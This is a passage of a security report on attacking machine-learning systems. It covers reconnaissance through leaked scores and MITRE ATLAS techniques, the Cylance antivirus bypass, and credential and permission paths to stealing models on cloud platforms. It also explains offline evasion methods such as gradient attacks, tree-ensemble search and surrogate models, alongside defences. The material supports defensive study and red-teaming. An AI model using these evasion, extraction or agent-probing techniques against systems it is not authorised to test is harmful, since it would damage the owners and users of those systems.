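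Product literature can also reveal how often a model is updated. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), its researchers' account of how they bypassed the Cylance malware detector, lists infrequent updates among the advantages of AI antivirus products. A vendor can train a model once and use it for years, so an attacker's working bypass may also last for years.

Public documents can be wrong about the live service. A patent may describe a design the company never built, and a paper may describe an earlier model. The team has to check what it has read against internal files or the service's behaviour.

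### Internal files

Once inside, a team can look up details it previously had to guess. MITRE's Discover AI Artifacts technique covers searches of private code repositories, model collections and the systems that manage training data. Feature code shows the model's exact inputs, a configuration file may list every possible output, and a retraining job's settings show its schedule.

Knowing the input features can save an enormous amount of searching. Suppose a request for a virtual machine has 20 fields with five possible settings each. That makes 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. If the feature code shows that the model uses only four of the fields, 5⁴ = 625 combinations remain, and the team can try them all. (The numbers are invented.)

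Recognising the right file takes some experience, which Anderson supplied in the Azure exercise. Will Pearce, then leading the red team at Azure Trustworthy ML, and Giorgio Severi, a PhD student, spoke at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2021. Their slides, *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, list 30 file endings common in machine-learning work. Some nearly always indicate a model, but others, such as those for spreadsheets and compressed archives, turn up on every company's servers, so the list is only a start.

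MITRE has since added techniques that don't depend on finding a file. Cloud Service Discovery, added in April 2025, means listing the cloud services an account can see, including any that run AI models. Process Discovery, added that October, means listing the programs running on a machine.

### What the outputs reveal

Pearce and Severi rank a model's outputs by how much they help an attacker. A label alone, such as "cat", is useful. A label with one score, such as "cat: 999", is more useful, and scores for several classes, such as "cat: 850, dog: 149", are the most useful.

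The difference matters when the attacker makes a small change to the picture. Suppose the scores move to 800 for cat and 199 for dog. An attacker who sees both scores can tell that the change is pushing the picture towards "dog". One who sees only the cat score can tell that it fell, but not which other score rose. One who sees only the label still gets "cat" and learns very little.

The spam filter from earlier shows how much more an attacker learns from a score than from a verdict. The spammer's message scores 6, and the threshold is 4. The spammer adds the word "agenda". If the filter returns its score, the spammer sees it fall to 4.5 and knows that the word has a weight of −1.5. If the filter returns only its verdict, the message stays in quarantine, and the spammer learns only that one "agenda" wasn't enough. A second copy brings the score down to 3 and gets the message through. Even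 then, the spammer knows only that the weight is between −2 and −1.

With this simple kind of filter, a spammer who sees scores could send one message per word and learn every weight. A real model would take more work, but the principle is similar.

Hiding the scores doesn't stop every attack. Pearce and Severi give two example evasion methods, one that needs scores and one that needs only labels. They also list a way to work out from labels alone whether a particular record was in the training data. They say model inversion, which tries to reconstruct what a training class looks like, does need confidence scores.

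Scores often appear where nobody meant to publish them. The slides recommend looking for numbers "in seemingly arbitrary places", including email headers, where Pearce had found Proofpoint's. In March 2025, MITRE gave this technique its own ATLAS entry, *Discover AI Model Outputs*. The page of the same name in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, defines such outputs as ones that the system doesn't need in order to function and that aren't intended for the user.

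A team can also learn the full set of answers a model can give, which ATLAS calls the model's ontology. MITRE's own face-identification exercise depended on knowing the ontology. Working out the type of model from its answers is less well established. ATLAS labels that technique "feasible" but labels finding the ontology "demonstrated".

The newest entries are mostly about AI agents, whose scores matter less than what they can access. MITRE's Discover AI Agent Configuration technique, from September 2025, includes prompting an agent to list its tools. Active Scanning, the ATLAS technique for probing a target from outside, now covers emailing an organisation's service addresses to see whether an AI agent replies.

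### The Cylance case

Skylight's work on Cylance, which was outside research rather than a red-team exercise, used all of these sources. The product ran on customers' computers, and the researchers switched on its detailed logging, which recorded a score for each file. A slightly altered copy of a well-known hacking tool scored −852 on a scale from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the safest.

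Skylight Cyber learned the outline of the design from patents and public talks. One source described the engine as an ensemble, meaning a group of models, and they found a component with a matching name in the product's code. The model file that came with the product was encrypted, but they didn't need to decrypt it at first because they could run the product's own scoring code on files they chose. Their test gave the hacking tool a score of −0.852764, which matched the log and confirmed that they had found the right part of the product.

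The model turned each program into 7,000 numbers. Three matrix multiplications then reduced these to 256, another 256 and finally a single score. After that came a second mechanism that could override the first. It compared the program with a few dozen stored examples, which Cylance called centroids, by measuring the distance

d(x, c) = √[(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)²]

Here x is the program's list of features and c is the stored example. If the distance was small enough, the product treated the program as a known exception, regardless of the main model's output.

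Skylight considered making malware resemble one of the approved programs, but dropped the idea because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. One of the approved programs was a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the main model had once misclassified the game, and that Cylance had added an exception for it and later retrained the model to accept it. If so, the model might have learned to treat text from the game as a sign that a file was safe.

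Skylight's researchers added text from the game to the hacking tool, and the tool's score rose from −852 to 999. According to Skylight, the method worked on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019. In a set of 384 malicious files, the product marked 88.54% as safe after the researchers added the text more than once.

The *Case Studies Page* credits the override instead. Skylight's account is more convincing because the researchers did the work and saw the score itself change. The override was useful mainly as a clue to what the main model had learned.

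Cylance denied that the bypass was universal and said its model reached wrong conclusions only "in limited circumstances", according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. Even at 50%, an attacker with a few different pieces of malware would probably get at least one through.

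The company said it made three changes:

- It added checks to the code that reads files, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score.
- It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Cylance didn't mention the log or the override in its statement. The company learned of the problem on 18 July 2019, and CERT dates the automatic update to 21 July. Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw, but on 7 September Skylight said the bypass still worked on the home edition. Skylight hadn't been able to check the business edition.

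### Is it worth hiding the details?

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. By that standard, keeping a model's design secret is a poor defence, and the Cylance case gives some support to this view. The company had encrypted the model and obscured the code, but the product had to use the model on the customer's own machine, so a determined customer could use it too. CERT Coordination Center expected Skylight's method to expose features that attackers could manipulate in other machine-learning security products. It also thought the features Cylance had left in place "almost certainly" gave attackers enough to manipulate.

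A model's owner has no key to change after a leak, and retraining takes time and may not remove the weakness, so it is more worthwhile to slow attackers down. Unnecessary scores speed them up by revealing more than a verdict does. A safe-or-malicious verdict carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A whole-number score from −1000 to +1000 has 2,001 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 2,001, or almost 11 bits.

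Removing the scores from Cylance's log probably wouldn't have protected the product, because the researchers could run the scoring code themselves. There is a stronger case for hiding scores in a cloud service, where outsiders can see only the outputs. PromptRiskDB lists measures such as showing fewer results, giving less specific labels, making numbers less precise and limiting the number of queries.

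Making numbers less precise can be a weaker defense than it sounds. If the spam filter rounds its scores to whole numbers, the spammer can add "agenda" ten times instead of once. The score falls from 6 to −9, and dividing the difference by ten again gives the weight of −1.5. It would be better to omit the score from the delivered message and show it only to the mail administrator, who may need it to set the threshold.

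A second check is a better use of money than secrecy, because it can still work when the attacker knows about it. According to Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Skylight's researchers thought the list of exceptions became a fatal flaw only because Cylance had no conventional signatures or rules to double-check the model. CERT also advised vendors to keep using traditional detection alongside machine learning. Removing scores that nobody uses is still sensible, since it costs little.

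### Which reconnaissance can a defender see?

Reading papers and patents on third-party websites leaves nothing for the target to find. Visits to the target's own site appear in its web logs but look like any others. Downloading its public datasets or models is slightly more revealing because, as MITRE notes, a company that hosts these itself has some information about who has accessed them, especially if users must register.

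Defenders have the best chance of catching intruders while they search inside the organisation, provided logging is turned on. If an account that normally opens two code repositories suddenly searches fifty, that is a good reason to call its owner. Defenders could also leave a decoy model file where no employee has a reason to open it, so that any access raises an alarm. Attackers may check for monitoring first, and MITRE's description of Cloud Service Discovery includes finding out which security and logging services are running.

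The owner of a live model can see the queries sent to it, and the number a red team needs depends on the task. Working out every possible label or copying the model's behaviour takes many queries, and an account that receives nearly every label the model can produce would look odd. Checking a finished attack may take only a few. Reading a score in the header of an email that would have arrived anyway takes no extra queries.

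Skylight's researchers tested on their own copy of the product and controlled everything on it, including the log that helped them. A vendor that ships its model to customers should assume it won't see this stage of an attack.

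## How can a valid account lead to model files and training data?

An attacker with a valid account can read model files and training data if the account has permission to read them, or if it gives access to a key or another identity that does. Microsoft's red team began its Azure exercise with an ordinary login and found storage that too many accounts could read. MITRE D3FEND's *Valid Accounts* also counts API keys, which programs use to identify themselves, as accounts. It notes that stolen credentials may let an attacker change AI artefacts as well as find more of them.

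### How cloud permissions fit together

Suppose the company with the spam filter trains and runs it on a cloud platform. A data scientist signs in with a personal account and opens a workspace, where the platform groups a project's code, data and models. They write code in a notebook, a document that contains code and its results. A rented computer runs the code and saves the trained model to storage. The best version goes into the model registry, ready for the serving machine.

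An Azure Machine Learning workspace is mostly a front end for files stored elsewhere. *Uncovering Azure's Silent Threats*, Surana's 2023 talk on Trend Micro's research into the service, shows that the notebooks, datasets, models, scripts and logs are all stored in one linked storage account. Anyone who can open that account can therefore reach the files without going through the workspace and its permissions.

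The rented computers have to read files when nobody is logged in, so the platform gives them service identities, which are accounts for programs. A data scientist might not have permission to open the mail archive, while the identity that runs training jobs does. But the data scientist writes the code for those jobs and could tell one to copy the archive. What an account can really reach is therefore

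reach(u) = P(u) ∪ reach(v₁) ∪ reach(v₂) ∪ …

Here P(u) is everything that account u can open directly, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the other identities it can act as, either by running code under them or by finding their credentials. If the data scientist can open two storage buckets and the training identity can open 40, including those two, the data scientist can reach 40. An administrator who checks only the personal account will see two. (The numbers are invented.)

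### Managing a resource and reading its contents

Cloud platforms have separate permissions for managing a resource and for reading the data in it. Management permission lets someone create a storage account, change its settings or delete it, while data permission lets them open the files. An administrator often needs only the first and a data scientist only the second.

Permission to manage a storage account can also give access to its data if it lets the user retrieve a key. An Azure storage account has access keys that open everything in it, and Microsoft warns in a 2025 post about its Blob Storage service that a person who can list those keys may get full access to the data and bypass identity-based controls. Permission to list keys should therefore count as permission to read, change and delete every file.

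Azure Machine Learning used to give such keys to users with only the Reader role. Security researchers Aled Mehta and Christian Philipov found that a Reader could get the credentials for a workspace's data connections. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* reports the same problem with the storage account that holds the notebooks. The key allowed writing as well as reading, so someone who was only supposed to view the workspace could have added code to a colleague's notebook and waited for it to run.

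Microsoft fixed the flaw that let users with the Reader role get the workspace's stored credentials. Anyone who can write to the workspace can still get them, and some of these credentials give access to databases and data lakes (large central stores of company data) outside it.

### Why data scientists can read so much

Data scientists need to read a lot of files to do their jobs. If a spam filter starts blocking invoices, the person investigating will want the current model, the previous one and the mail each was trained on. In ClearML, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, any team member can access and test a model a colleague has logged, according to the security company HiddenLayer.

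Narrow permissions are also tedious to maintain. With 12 data scientists and 30 datasets, an administrator must make 12 × 30 = 360 decisions, and revisit some of them whenever somebody joins or a project changes. Giving the whole team access to the whole project takes one decision. Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, blame the rush to adopt AI for much of the neglect of security. (MLOps is the work of building, releasing and maintaining models.) Haste probably explains some of it, but a company with plenty of time would still be tempted to give the whole team access.

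### Direct read access

The simplest way is to download the files using the access the account already has. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks carried out by Brett Hawkins and his colleagues at X-Force Red, the IBM team that attacks clients' systems at their request. One attack began with Amazon cloud credentials left in a public GitLab account. The credentials gave read-only access to SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, and S3, its storage service, which was enough to list the registered models and download all their files.

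Amazon had nothing to repair, because its platform did what the customer had told it to do.

To replace a model with a tampered one, the attacker needed write access to S3 but still only read access to SageMaker. Limiting who can edit models in SageMaker therefore provides very little protection if many employees can write to the underlying storage.

Hawkins and Thompson had already demonstrated thefts of models and training data from Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), an academic survey, cites this work as evidence that the platforms are "vulnerable to attacks by adversaries with valid credentials". As a description of theft, that wording is a little unfair to the platforms, because a service that lets an employee download a model will also let a thief download it with the employee's login. The research does show that this login may be all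 the thief needs.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Research Highlights Vulnerabilities in MLOps Platforms* lists familiar controls: multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and role-based access for Azure, frequent changes of credentials for BigML, and fewer permissions for service accounts on Vertex AI. Multi-factor authentication helps most with people's passwords but usually doesn't protect keys used by programs, so those keys need expiry dates and limits on the network addresses that can use them.

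### Credentials left in notebooks and logs

An account without access to a model may still let an attacker read a password that gives access. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker gets into a company by phishing, reaches a data scientist's workstation and finds the login for Azure Machine Learning. A notebook there contains the plain-text password for MLflow, a separate system where the company registers its models. The attacker uses the password to download the models.

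The data scientist had presumably put the password in the notebook because it had to send its results to MLflow. To fix this, the notebook can fetch the password from a secrets store when it runs. This keeps the password out of copies of the notebook, though someone who can run code as the data scientist may still be able to fetch it.

Platforms also leave credentials in logs and configuration files. Surana found storage keys in both on Azure Machine Learning's compute instances, the rented computers on which data scientists run notebooks. Each instance used the key to connect to the workspace's shared files, and start-up software had recorded it. A web log on the same machine contained users' access tokens, which temporarily prove that somebody has signed in. People post error logs on public sites when they want help, so a key in a log can become public.

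Surana also found a background service that let other machines on the same private network read an instance's logs without logging in. Microsoft fixed this and the exposed keys in 2023. Customers couldn't have prevented either by choosing better permissions, but they could limit the damage by changing keys regularly and keeping unrelated machines off the network.

Clearview AI also left credentials in its code repository, and its server issued a valid account to anyone who registered. The credentials gave access to storage buckets containing both finished and unreleased versions of the company's apps. The security firm SpiderSilk discovered the leak, according to Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps*.

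IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI’s internal data* reports that Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said the leak had exposed no personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers. The video samples in the company's buckets seem to contradict this, unless nobody in them was recognisable or he meant only data about customers and searches. The leak was Clearview's second lapse in about two months. SC Media reports that in February the company told customers a hacker had stolen its entire client list.

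Closing registration would have kept strangers out, but any employee who could read the code could still have used the bucket keys, and so could anyone who had already copied them. After a leak like this, the company has to replace every credential in the repository, including those in old versions of the code.

### Computers that can do more than their users

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when a less privileged user can get it to misuse its authority. Machine-learning platforms are prone to this problem because they are designed to run users' code on computers with access to data.

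Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two cases in Vertex AI. Its *ModeLeak* (November 2024) reports that permission to create a custom training job was enough to let a user run code under a Google-managed service identity. By default, that identity could read all the project's storage buckets and the tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and could create and delete buckets.

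In the other case, Unit 42 used permission to deploy a model. It deployed a malicious one in its own test project and found that the serving computer's identity could read the files of every other model deployed there. These included adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google had disabled the export button for such models in its web console, but the identity could copy the adapter files from storage. Google fixed both problems.

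Orca Security, a cloud-security company, showed that an Azure Machine Learning user who could write only to a workspace's storage could replace scripts that scheduled jobs would later run on a workspace computer. The new scripts then ran with the permissions of the computer's service identity. In one test, they ran with the permissions of the person who had created the computer, because single sign-on was on by default. That person owned the entire Azure subscription, and the low-privileged account ended up owning it too.

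Microsoft replied that this was by design, since it treats access to a workspace's storage as equivalent to access to the workspace's computers. It clarified its documentation, then changed the service so that scheduled jobs use a snapshot of the code and later edits in storage don't affect them. Microsoft also committed to turning off single sign-on by default in a future version.

Microsoft's position makes sense for files inside one workspace. People who share a workspace already run each other's code, and the product may not be able to enforce a boundary between the workspace's storage and its computers. The position is much less convincing when access to storage can be used to reach resources outside the workspace, as it was in Orca's tests. A customer who gives a contractor access to one storage account is unlikely to think this gives access to the whole subscription.

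Providers still disagreed with researchers about such cases in 2026. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a report from the security company XM Cyber, describes a problem with Ray on Vertex AI, a Google service that spreads large computing jobs over many machines. A user with the read-only Viewer role could get full control of the cluster's main machine and take over its service identity. That identity could read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data, though a limit on its token stopped it from changing other accounts' permissions. Google told the researchers that the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team.

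A role called Viewer shouldn't lead to permission to write, even though the service may have been working as its engineers intended. Customers choose such roles by name, usually without reading all the permissions. Shparaga and Hasson advise removing the relevant permission from everyone who doesn't need the computers.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) reports that the default service identity of an AI agent deployed on Vertex AI could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. An agent that answers questions about office hours could have opened the spam filter's training data if both were in the same project. Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers give each agent a custom service account with only the permissions it needs, which closes the path only for customers who know they have to do it.

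### Shared and exposed registries

Some container registries don't require a valid account. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro count more than 8,000 registries exposed on the internet, with 1,453 AI models in them. They downloaded over 20,000 container images, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run, sometimes including a model. The registries were supposed to be private, and PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record attributes the exposure to some combination of misconfiguration, missing login checks and poor network separation.

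About 70% of the registries, some 5,600, also allowed outsiders to upload, so an attacker could replace an image there with one containing an altered model. The 20,000 images contained 1,453 models, or about one for every 14 images, so most of what was exposed had nothing to do with AI.

The date of the count is uncertain. Trend Micro said in 2025 that the number of exposed registries had doubled since 2023, but PromptRiskDB dates the exercise to September 2023. If they refer to the same count, at least one is wrong, so the figure is weak evidence of a trend. Trend Micro also describes its ATLAS case study as based on a real-world poisoning attack, but Oliveira and Fiser say they simulated one, and ATLAS labels it an exercise.

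No single provider could fix all the registries, because some ran on companies' own machines and others on various cloud services. Each owner has to require a login, block access from the public internet and limit uploads to the system that builds the images.

Unit 42 found a flaw in Google's software for uploading models that also let outsiders in without an account. The software stored uploads in a bucket with a predictable name and didn't check who owned the bucket, so a customer's model could go to an attacker. *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google has fixed the flaw and that Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. Tighter permissions on the customer's accounts wouldn't have prevented such an attack, because the attacker didn't need to use those accounts.

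The table lists the main access paths by the permission that opens them.

| Research | Starting permission | What it exposed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins, SageMaker | Read-only access to the platform and storage | Registered models | Read access only to named buckets, from known addresses |
| Hawkins, MLflow | Data scientist's login | Password in a notebook, then registered models | Secrets store |
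| Surana, Azure | Access to a compute instance's logs or settings | Storage keys, then notebooks, data and models | Microsoft's fix; regular key changes |
| NetSPI, Azure | Reader role on the workspace | Storage keys | Microsoft's fix; few people with write access |
| Orca Security, Azure | Write access to workspace storage | Anything the computer's identity could open | Restricted write access; single sign-on off |
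| Unit 42, Vertex AI | Creating a training job | All the project's storage | Google's fix; narrow service identities |
| Unit 42, Vertex AI | Deploying a model | All deployed models in the project | Google's fix; separate test and production projects |
| Shparaga and Hasson, Vertex AI | Viewer role | Storage and BigQuery data, with write access | Removal of the permission from ordinary viewers |
| Unit 42, Vertex AI | Deploying an agent | All the project's storage buckets | Custom service account |
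| Oliveira and Fiser, container registries | None | Images containing 1,453 models | Login and private network |

### Why copying a model looks like ordinary work

Data scientists download models every day. If 20 of them each download five models a day, 250 days a year, they make 25,000 legitimate downloads. If an alert wrongly flags 1% of these, the security team gets 250 false alarms a year. If there is also one theft and the alert catches it, only one alarm in 251, or about 0.4%, is real. After a few months, the team will probably stop reading the alarms carefully.

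Combining signs helps. Suppose the alert fires only when a download is unusually large and also comes from an unfamiliar place, and each happens in 1% of legitimate downloads. If the two are independent, 25,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2.5 false alarms remain, and a theft that shows both signs is one of about 3.5 alarms. (In practice they won't be quite independent, because someone who works from a hotel may also download a lot of files before the flight.)

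Microsoft's monitoring product has alerts for unusual locations, applications and volumes of data. Hawkins offers a rule that triggers when one account, at one network address, lists the models, looks up the details of one and downloads files, all within 24 hours. The rule detected his own simulated theft, but he doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A new employee exploring the registry would probably trigger it too, so it is better used to start an investigation than to lock an account.

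These alerts depend on logs that somebody has to turn on. Hawkins advises companies to enable logging on the storage behind the models and to add logging options when they start MLflow. According to NetSPI, Azure's ordinary activity log records requests for storage keys, but recording changes to notebook files requires extra settings. Requests for keys are particularly worth watching because few people have a reason to make them.

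Even a complete storage log may not identify who took the files. A storage key belongs to the storage account, so a record of its use doesn't show who used it. When a training job copies data, the log shows the job's service identity, and an investigator has to find out who submitted the job. Companies can make the person easier to trace by turning off shared keys where the platform allows it and giving each job its own identity.

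### Download limits and separation of duties

A download limit works much better for large models than for small ones. With a limit of 10 gigabytes per account per day, one account would need 50 days to steal a 500-gigabyte language model. A spam filter's weights might take up five megabytes, and no practical limit would stop anyone from copying them. Training data fall in between, since a thief may need only a sample to train a useful copy of the model.

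A retraining job may legitimately read the entire mail archive every night, so a cap on reading would break the service. Limiting what leaves the training computers works better, since most of them need to contact only a few known addresses. Microsoft warns that attackers can copy data to another Azure subscription over Microsoft's internal network and slow their transfers to stay under alert thresholds. Checks limited to public internet traffic or sudden peaks would miss these transfers.

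Separation of duties means no account can complete a sensitive task alone. Unit 42 recommends keeping development and test environments separate from production, and letting very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones. For the spam filter, data scientists could train models in a development project, a second person could approve a release, and an automated job could copy the model into production. No personal account would need to read the production files. Hawkins also suggests giving staff separate accounts for machine-learning systems, so that a password stolen from someone's email account doesn't also give access to the registry.

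Restricting access to the production model slows repairs. If the filter starts blocking every invoice, for example, the person who understands the model can't open the production copy to fix it. Companies usually need an emergency procedure, such as temporary access that a colleague approves and that expires after a few hours.

Separating development from production also has to include the data. If the development project contains the same mail archive as production, an attacker with a developer's login can train a close copy of the filter without touching the production model, much as Anderson says his team did at Microsoft. Developers could work on a smaller or artificial dataset while a job with its own identity does the final training on the real mail. That job should run only code that a second person has reviewed, because a developer could otherwise use it to copy the archive.

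## What can attackers compute offline once they hold the model or its data?

Before sending anything to the live service, an attacker with a copy of the model can find inputs it will get wrong. An attacker with only the training data can train a surrogate model and search for such inputs on that. How well the search works depends on the kind of model and on which changes to an input are possible in practice.

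### The smallest change that works

In the search for the smallest change δ to an input x, the attacker has to get the model's score across its decision threshold while keeping the input valid:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to s(x + δ) ≤ t and x + δ ∈ A

Here s is the model's score and t is the threshold above which the service flags an input. A is the set of inputs the attacker can submit, and ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change.

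Take a model with three features and a threshold of 0:

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1

The input (1.0, 0.5, 0.4) scores 2 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.7, so the service flags it. Suppose the attacker can move every feature by up to e. The best move is to lower x₁, raise x₂ and lower x₃, which lowers the score to 0.7 − 3.5e. The score reaches the threshold at e = 0.2, when the input is (0.8, 0.7, 0.2).

This solution minimizes the largest change to any one feature, but the three changes add up to 0.6. An attacker who wants the smallest total change would instead lower only x₁, by 0.35, because x₁ has the largest weight.

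### Following the gradient

The best move was easy to find because the weights show how the score responds to each feature. For a more complicated model, the same information comes from the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases. The linear model's gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) for every input. A neural network's gradient varies with the input, but anyone with the weights can calculate it.

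The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once, moving every feature by e in whichever direction lowers the score:

x′ = x − e · sign(∇s(x))

For the linear model, this gives the exact answer. With a neural network, the gradient may change along the way, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − η∇s(xₖ))

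η sets the length of each step. The projection Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted input if a step goes too far. For example, if the attacker has limited the length of the total change to 0.04 and a step brings it to 0.05, the projection multiplies the change by 0.8.

The method works for any goal that has a gradient. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening*, apply it to a simulated system that assigns computing tasks to virtual machines. The system sorts earlier requests into groups and sends each new request to the group with the nearest centre. Their attacker wants a request to end up in the wrong group, so the quantity to minimise is

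‖x + δ − c′‖² − ½‖x + δ − c‖²

where c is the centre of the request's proper group and c′ is the centre of the group the attacker prefers. Minimising it pulls the request towards c′ and pushes it away from c.

With a single feature and group centres at 0.3 and 0.5, the boundary between the groups is at 0.4. A request at 0.43 needs a change of 0.03 to cross it, while one at 0.47 needs 0.07. The simulation limited changes to 0.04, so the attacker could move only requests already near a boundary. Salmi and Bogucka acknowledge that their groups were very close together, which helped the attacker.

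### Searching decision trees

Gradients are no use against decision trees. Suppose a tree adds 2 to a request's score if the request is for more than 8 processor cores and subtracts 1 if it isn't. Cutting the request from 16 cores to 9 doesn't change the score, but cutting it to 8 lowers the score by 3. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so the attacker can't use it to work out which way to change the request. According to *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), this is the main reason researchers had paid so little attention to attacks on trees. Companies use tree models widely, usually in ensembles that combine the outputs of many trees.

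Alternatively, the attacker can write the problem as a long list of yes-or-no choices and give it to a general-purpose solver. This finds the smallest change, but the problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so no known method stays fast on every large case. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives an efficient exact method for the special case of stumps, which are trees with only one split. Since each stump uses one feature, the attacker can work out the effect of changing each feature separately.

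*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents a faster, approximate method. An input to an ensemble reaches one end point, or leaf, in each tree, and all inputs that reach the same combination of leaves get the same score. The attacker can therefore search combinations of leaves instead of feature values. The search starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and changes one leaf at a time. It keeps a change if the model still gets the new input wrong and that input is closer to the original input. It stops when no single change helps.

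An ensemble of 200 trees with 256 leaves each has 256²⁰⁰ combinations of one leaf per tree, a number with 482 digits. But changing the leaf in just one tree of a given combination leads to at most 200 × 255 = 51,000 others. Many of those are impossible because two trees would require contradictory values of the same feature.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using a model with ten classes and 200 trees per class. The exact solver took 375 seconds per image. Their method took 0.237 seconds, and its changes were about twice the smallest possible size. Three methods that used only the model's outputs took 1.8 to 4.42 seconds and made changes 4 to 14 times the smallest possible size.

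An attacker working offline can easily wait four seconds, and a change 14 times larger than necessary may not matter if no person will look at the input. An attacker who can run a stolen model but can't read its internals is therefore not much worse off than one who can. Skylight's researchers were in roughly this position when they ran Cylance's scoring code without decrypting the model file.

### Changes an attacker can really make

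In the linear example, the attacker could move every feature in either direction. Suppose instead that x₁ can't change, because it reflects the part of a malicious program that does the damage. The score then falls only to 0.7 − 1.5e, so e has to be about 0.47 to bring the score to zero.

Even this may be impossible, since it lowers x₃ from 0.4 to about −0.07. If x₃ is a count, it can't go below zero, so the attacker can lower it by at most 0.4 and has to raise x₂ by 0.5 to make up the difference. An attacker who can only add things has to rely entirely on raising x₂.

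| What the attacker can change | Largest change needed to one feature |
|---|---|
| All three features, up or down | 0.2 |
| Only x₂ and x₃ | About 0.47 |
| Only x₂ and x₃, with neither below zero | 0.5 |
| Any feature, but only upwards | 0.7 |

The last row describes many real attackers. They can add text to a program without affecting how it runs, as Skylight did, but removing code may break it.

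*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) covers this difficulty in general. The "problem space" contains real objects, such as files, whereas the calculations above are done on features. The attacker can use a calculated list of features only if some working file has them.

Changing a real object may also change features the attacker meant to leave alone, which the 2019 paper calls side-effect features. Suppose the attacker raises x₂ by adding text to a file, and x₃ depends on the file's length. If x₃ rises by 0.4 for each unit added to x₂, each unit lowers the score by 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the attacker has to raise x₂ by 0.875 rather than 0.7.

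The paper identifies two main ways to search. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker calculates which features to change and then looks for a real modification that changes them. In a problem-driven search, the attacker starts with modifications that leave the object working and keeps the ones that help the attack. The second way may waste more attempts, but every result is usable, and offline attempts take very few resources.

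An altered input sometimes changes again after the attacker has finished with it. Pearce and Severi warn attackers that JPG compression can undo their changes to a picture.

Some malware detectors take a program's behaviour as input, using counts of events inside the processor while the program runs. In *Adversarial Attack on Microarchitectural Events based Malware Detectors*, Dinakarrao, Amberkar and colleagues (2019) cut the accuracy of such detection from 82.76% to 18.04%. An attacker can raise these counts by making a program do extra work, but can't lower them below what the program needs to do its job.

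Attackers can't request arbitrary amounts of cloud resources. Providers usually sell virtual machines in fixed sizes, so an attacker who calculates an optimum of 5.3 cores has to try 4 and 8 and check the score again. The account may also have a quota. Some placement models use the customer's history, which an attacker can change only by behaving differently over time.

As with spam, the change to a resource request doesn't need to be small. The attacker is more likely to worry about the bill and whether the request will stand out in the logs.

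Defenders can make use of the features that are harder to change. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) summarises an earlier method of training trees that accounts for how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. In the linear example, the designer would want the model to rely mostly on x₁.

### Training a surrogate

An attacker who has the data but not the model needs to train a surrogate. If the data are already labeled, as in an archive of sorted spam, the attacker doesn't need the live service. Otherwise, the attacker can send inputs to the service and use its answers as labels. The attacker then trains several types of model, tests each on inputs kept back from training, and keeps the one that agrees most often with the target. Agreement matters more than accuracy because a good surrogate should reproduce the target's mistakes, such as letting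 the same spam through.

Suppose the attacker trains a surrogate of the linear model and gets weights of (1.8, −1.1, 0.6) and a bias of −1. The surrogate gives the original input a score of 0.49, so the attacker calculates that e = 0.14 will be enough. On the real model, that change leaves a score of 0.7 − 3.5 × 0.14 = 0.21, so the service still flags the input. An attacker with a surrogate should therefore use a somewhat larger e than the calculated threshold.

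Pearce and Severi call copying a model "the most fundamental attack primitive" and recommend doing it all the time.

Attackers may not need much data to begin. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes training two substitutes for a model on Google's prediction service, starting from 100 images of handwritten digits. The researchers didn't know what kind of model Google used, but suspected it was fairly simple.

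### Comparing what attackers hold

An attacker with both the model and its data is in the strongest position. The data contain real examples that already produce the output the attacker wants, and these are good starting points for a search. The data also show which values are normal. If every recorded request is for between 1 and 64 cores, a request for 700 would be a poor choice even if it produced the desired output, because it would stand out.

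An attacker who has only the model must invent starting inputs and find out how the service prepares its inputs. Many services rescale features before passing them to the model, for example by dividing the amount of memory requested by the maximum available. An attacker who doesn't know that maximum will give the copied model incorrectly scaled values.

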